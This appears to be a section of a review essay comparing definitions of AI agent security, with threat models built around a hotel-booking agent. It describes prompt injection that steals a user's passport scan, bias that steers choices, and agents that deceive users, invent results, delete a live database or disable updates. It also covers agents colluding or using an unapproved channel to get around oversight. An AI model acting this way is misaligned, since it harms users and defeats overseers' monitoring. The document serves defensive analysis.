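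### The user's goal as something to protect

The earliest list came from a workshop that Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, held with the think tank RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) sets three aims: protecting agents from outside attackers, protecting a user's assets and goals from her own agent, and protecting everyone else from agents built to do harm.

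A user can't protect herself from her own agent by denying it access to her calendar and payment card, because it needs them to do its task. But she, or someone working for her, can monitor the agent's inner workings, restrict its tools and check what it sends out, which she couldn't do with a stranger's software.

To explain what it means to protect a goal, Nichols and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to compare health insurance policies. If the agent searches by her criteria but misses a fact that would have changed her mind, it has done the task badly, but the integrity of her goal is intact. If someone set the agent up to steer every user to one policy, her goal has lost its integrity, even if she would have picked that policy anyway. The same is true when an agent steers users to a hotel that pays its provider. Because most people will use agents that someone else built,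 Nichols and colleagues also want ways for a layperson to tell whether an agent pursues its stated goal.

"Goal integrity" has a narrower meaning in a taxonomy from September 2026. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and sorted the threats into 32 families. In their definition, an agent has goal integrity if it pursues its authorised objective "without adversarial redirection", so a biased agent violates it only if whoever biased it counts as an adversary. They keep confidentiality, integrity and availability, and add five more properties:

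- **State and knowledge integrity:** nobody changes the agent's memories, observations or retrieved facts without authority.
- **Action and authorisation integrity:** every action stays within the authority the agent received, even when it combines several tools or passes work to another agent.
- **Interaction and trust integrity:** the agent treats each message according to where it came from and what authority its sender has.
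- **Oversight and accountability:** supervisors can see important actions, trace them to their source and stop them.
- **Physical safety:** an agent that controls a machine doesn't cause injury or damage, which permission alone cannot guarantee.

Baek and colleagues label each threat T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩. S is the part of the system affected, B is the boundary the threat crosses, P is the property it violates, and A is the kind of agent system researchers have tested it on. The stolen passport scan and the steered booking share S and B, because in both, text from the environment corrupts the agent's reasoning. They differ in P, since the theft violates confidentiality and the steering violates goal integrity. If P could only be one of the classic aims, the steered booking would have no obvious label for it.

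### Harm that no attacker intended

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises the list of ten risks for agents that OWASP, the security organisation, released in December 2025. Most are familiar kinds of attack or weakness, such as hijacked goals, misused tools, stolen credentials and poisoned memory. Two, rogue agents and the exploitation of people's trust in agents, go beyond these.

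Their example of a rogue agent is the Replit agent that deleted a live database, which Princeton's researchers treat as a reliability failure. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes rogue agents as "compromised or misaligned" and acting maliciously while appearing legitimate. That description covers an agent that no outsider has tampered with, but "maliciously" fits the Replit case poorly, since an agent can delete a database without intending harm.

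The entry on trust covers confident explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. According to SecureFlag, a company that trains programmers in security, either an attacker or an unsafe design can exploit this trust. The agent's part is hard to detect afterwards because the log shows only that the user approved. If an agent persuaded its user that a hotel needed her passport scan, the log would record her consent but not the false reason the agent gave. To be useful to an investigator, the log must also record what the agent told her before she agreed.

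The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, counts accidental harm to users as part of agent security in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), but concentrates on prompt injection, poisoned memory and compromised tools. The document leaves out the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, a threat that Nichols and colleagues include in their third aim.

The brief recommends watching for three capabilities that are dangerous together, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The hotel agent has all three, because it reads a calendar, opens hotels' web pages and writes to the organiser. Removing any one of them would make it much harder to steal the passport scan, but would also make the agent less useful. It would not necessarily prevent the steered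 booking, because the hotel can win that booking without private data if the agent reads its page and has permission to book.

Baek and colleagues count deceptive or misaligned behaviour as a security problem when an adversary causes it, when someone implants it, or when it can be exploited as a security failure, but they don't treat alignment failures in general as attacks.

| Programme | Who or what may cause harm | What it adds to the classic aims | What it leaves out or plays down | Work it asks for |
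|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols and colleagues | Outsiders, the user's own agent, agents built to attack | Integrity of the user's goal, readable and reliable records | Honest failures at a task | Proofs about agents' behaviour, flexible permissions, detection of collusion |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Attackers, faulty components, misaligned agents | Protection of people's trust, control of rogue agents | Paid recommendations have no entry | Practical controls, code samples, testing exercises |
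| Frontier Model Forum | Mainly attackers, also agents that misread their users | Actions that stay within the intended scope | Deliberate use of agents for cyberattacks | Temporary permissions, monitoring that respects privacy, tests of attacks and of reliability |
| Baek and colleagues | Mainly attackers, including compromised agents | Goals, authority, trust, oversight and physical safety | Alignment failures that nobody caused or can exploit | Reproducible tests of long-running agents, groups of agents and human oversight |

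### What researchers would have to build

A wider definition of security calls for different research, as the problem of false reports illustrates. Nichols and colleagues want every agent to produce a record of its actions that is both reliable and understandable. It is easy to achieve one without the other. Software outside the model can log every action and sign the log with a key the agent can't reach, but the log may be far too long to read. If a language model summarises it in three sentences, the summary may be wrong. Their own example is a booking, which they consider incomplete unless the user can understand what the agent booked and trust the record of it.

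They classify building logs that an agent cannot rewrite as an engineering task that needs no new capabilities. Summarizing those logs reliably still needs research, but it is a narrower problem than making AI truthful in general, because the log already contains everything the summary should report. A standard vocabulary of agent actions would help with these summaries. It could also record whether an action costs money, is reversible or needs approval, so that different products could apply the same rules.

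Another of their proposals would make an agent's credentials stop working if someone altered its code, its model or its standing instructions. Like remote attestation, this would catch a secret change but not a bias present from the start. The designers would also need a way to allow legitimate updates without letting attackers use the same route.

Proving that an agent is trying to achieve the user's goal is much harder, and Nichols and colleagues list it as an open problem. It would require advances in formal proofs about software and in understanding what happens inside AI models.

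### What companies told the US government

CAISI's January 2026 request for information about agent security drew more than 80 substantive comments. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) surveyed the comments for the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank. The most common request was that NIST extend its existing security frameworks to agents instead of building a separate regime. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, were among those who asked for this.

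Many of the same filings argue that agents differ in kind from ordinary software and chatbots, because they combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and a series of actions at machine speed. The two positions are compatible if old controls such as least privilege still work and need only new rules about where to apply them. The filings largely agree that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat and that defences inside the model are not enough. Several companies want at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model, which is the main remedy under the narrow view.

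Extending the frameworks would not resolve every disagreement. Anthropic and Microsoft argue that the existing US definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. New controls would not change those definitions, which influence what an organisation records, investigates and reports. Other filers asked for a shared database of AI vulnerabilities and for standard tests of agents' reliability.

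In May 2026 NIST published its own overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back their adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. Mackoul (2026), writing for a US computing research body in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, puts the change more strongly, calling the security of agents in many ways "fundamentally different" from earlier cybersecurity problems.

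NIST also has an initiative on standards for agents, and its choices could matter even if they are voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard to judge whether a company was careful, and government buyers and insurers to adopt it too. Their main concern is competition, because a company whose design for agent identity becomes the standard would gain a lasting advantage. The same reasoning applies to the definition of security. If a standard covered only attacks, a company could meet it while its agent routinely told conference organisers about users' medical appointments, and could cite its compliance as evidence of care.

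### Guidance from other governments and privacy regulators

The Australian Signals Directorate published guidance that takes a wide view of security, written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers five kinds of risk: excessive privileges, insecure design, unexpected behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and unclear accountability. The section on behaviour includes agents that deceive people or find harmful shortcuts. For example, an agent told to keep a computer running as much as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarting it.

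The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. An organisation that followed this advice strictly would not give an agent access to a mailbox containing passport scans. The agencies also want the people who design or run a system, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval.

The agencies also recommend that tool descriptions follow a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions and tend to pick the ones described more persuasively. The same rule would be much harder to impose on hotels' web pages. The recommendation treats an agent's susceptibility to persuasion as a security weakness, whether or not the person who wrote the description was an attacker.

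Privacy regulators start from the person whose data an organisation uses, so their analysis depends less on there being an attacker. Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, argues that agents strain two foundations of privacy law, consent and purpose limitation. Purpose limitation means that organisations may use data only for the purposes they collected it for. An agent that plans its own steps may use a calendar in a way nobody had in mind when the user connected it.

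On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission issued its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training*. The regulator had spent the preceding weeks in contact with several global technology companies about their agents and related model training. It leads the supervision of these companies under EU privacy law, so its view of what agents may do with personal data could affect users across Europe.

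Min reports in *The ADM moment* that from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose how computer programs use personal information in decisions that significantly affect people. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses that use such programs for significant decisions to give advance notice, explain the outcome, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. These duties suit an agent that decides an insurance claim better than one that books a room for its user, because a booking would rarely count as a significant decision.

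The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide body of privacy regulators, met in Brussels in November 2026. Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) mentions resolutions on privacy-enhancing technologies and on AI that uses children's data in education, and *AI and Education*, from the French regulator CNIL, confirms the education resolution. Neither subject is specific to agents. The Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) is more relevant to approval prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command when it appeared among routine ones, and oversight that fails in this way is hardly meaningful.

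### When agents depend on other agents

A threat model for a single agent can list the pages it reads and the tools it uses. When agents delegate work to other agents, the threat model also has to state which agents each one trusts and what happens if a trusted agent is wrong or lying.

Trust in an agent can spread further than anyone intended. In one scenario from the five countries' guidance, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

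Narrowing permissions at each step would limit what such an attacker could do directly, but the attacker could still give the other agents false information. Suppose the user's agent hires a booking agent that has no access to her calendar or mailbox. An attacker who takes over the booking agent can still report that every cheaper hotel is full. The user's agent will then approve a worse deal within its own authority, and every token in the chain will be valid.

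Failures can also build up without an attacker. In another of the guidance's scenarios, a small flaw makes several agents keep replanning and handing one another vague tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. An agent in the weakened system later picks a malicious tool, and its instructions spread through the group. A team responsible only for accidents or only for attacks would miss part of the problem.

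Small error rates add up when agents work in a chain. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, researchers at Princeton told NIST that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9 to 99.999 percent reliable. If a task passes through ten agents that are each 99.9 percent reliable, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, the chain succeeds about 99 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99).

A common remedy is to have agents check one another, and the five countries' agencies recommend that several agents approve actions of moderate risk. How much this helps depends on whether the agents fail independently. If three reviewers each miss a bad action 10 percent of the time and fail independently, all three will miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. If whatever fools one also fools the others, all three will miss it 10 percent of the time, and the extra reviewers add nothing. Agents that run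 on the same model are likely to share weaknesses.

Agents may also work together against the check. Baek and colleagues list collusion as a separate threat, along with Byzantine behaviour, in which a participant selectively deceives the others, for instance by telling different agents different things. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used an unapproved message board, which shows that designing a system without a channel between agents doesn't guarantee that they stay separate.

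The safest arrangement of agents depends on the threat. Baek and colleagues compare two studies that connected agents in different patterns. In one, an adversary tampered with the messages between agents, and agents linked in a chain were especially vulnerable. In the other, an adversary tried to extract personal information, and chains generally leaked less than most other patterns. The results are compatible because the adversaries had different powers and the studies measured different properties. Chains probably leak less because each agent has few neighbours to pass private data to, and they are probably more vulnerable to tampering because everything downstream depends on a single message.

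### Two threat models for one hotel booking

The narrow model below is based on the view that security consists of enforced limits. The wide model adds the properties that should be protected according to the other views.

| Question | Narrow threat model | Wide threat model |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection? | The passport scan, the payment card, existing bookings and the policy itself | Also the details in messages, the way the agent chooses, and the truth of its reports |
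| Who or what may cause harm? | Outsiders, and the AI model itself | Also the provider, other agents in the chain, and designs that mislead the user |
| What can they do? | Plant text, adapt it after each failure, and make the model request any action | Also sell influence over the choice, lie about other hotels, or ask for approval when the user is tired |
| What do the designers trust? | The monitor, its policy, the provider and the user's approvals | Independently reviewed enforcement code and, for checking reports, the hotel's records |
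| What falls outside the model? | A worse room within budget, a false report, a private detail sent to a permitted recipient | Ordinary errors, such as overrating the hotel's breakfast |

Under the narrow model, testers would try every way the agent could pay, send or cancel, including unusual ones such as editing a calendar invitation. They would check payments just above and below the price limit, with and without taxes. They would also give skilled attackers many attempts to make the agent break a rule. Only prohibited actions that took effect would count, so an agent that booked the attacker's hotel at a permitted 140 euros a night would pass.

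The wide model would keep those tests and add at least six others:

1. Put the medical appointment and the arrival time in one calendar entry, and count the messages to the organiser that mention the appointment.
2. Show the agent hotel pages with the same facts but different wording, and check whether its choice changes. Then let attackers write the pages.
3. Make the hotel's server reject the booking, and compare the agent's final report with the server's records.
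4. Hide an improper request for the passport scan among routine approval prompts, and count how many users refuse it.
5. Switch a hotel's commission on and off, and compare how often the agent picks that hotel.
6. Replace the booking agent with one that lies about vacancies, and see whether the user's agent checks with another source.

A company could easily afford the roughly 1,370 automated runs that three of these tests require: 300 for private details, 300 for false reports, and 770 to detect a commission that raises a hotel's share from 50 to 60 percent. The approval test costs more because it needs human participants, and outsiders need the provider's cooperation to run the commission test on a real product.

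### Where the research effort goes

Baek and colleagues examined 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or other materials, and found that most of the evidence concerned prompt injection and other attacks through text, memory and tools. Sixteen studies tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Human oversight, governance, and attacks that persist from one session to the next received less attention.

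The taxonomy's citations are similarly uneven. Baek and colleagues cite eight works on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, seven each on indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning, and one on manipulating the trust between people and agents. The taxonomy also gives little attention to physical safety, covering one family of threats that researchers had tested only on single agents.

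These counts partly reflect how Baek and colleagues searched. Their main query required terms such as "attack", "adversarial" or "prompt injection", so it could easily miss a study of an agent that reveals too much on its own. Inappropriate disclosure and false reports are less neglected than they appear in a survey of attacks. Inappropriate disclosure has several large benchmarks from 2026, and research on false reports is growing.

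The imbalance is probably also partly due to some properties being easier to measure. Software can check whether an injected instruction made an agent send a file, but a test of misplaced trust needs people. Even similar-looking scores may not be comparable, because in the studies that Baek and colleagues discuss, a successful attack could mean an action carried out, an altered answer to a multiple-choice question, or personal information recovered from an agent's output.

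Loyalty to the user when the provider's interests differ gets the least attention in these programmes. Neither the 32 threat families nor OWASP's list covers a provider that sells influence over its agent's choices. The issue is also absent from the ten main themes that Wallsten and Oh Lam found in the filings, which came mostly from companies and their trade associations. Nichols and colleagues come closest to addressing it with their insurance example, but researchers working on advertising in chatbots ran the experiments that measured sponsored recommendations.
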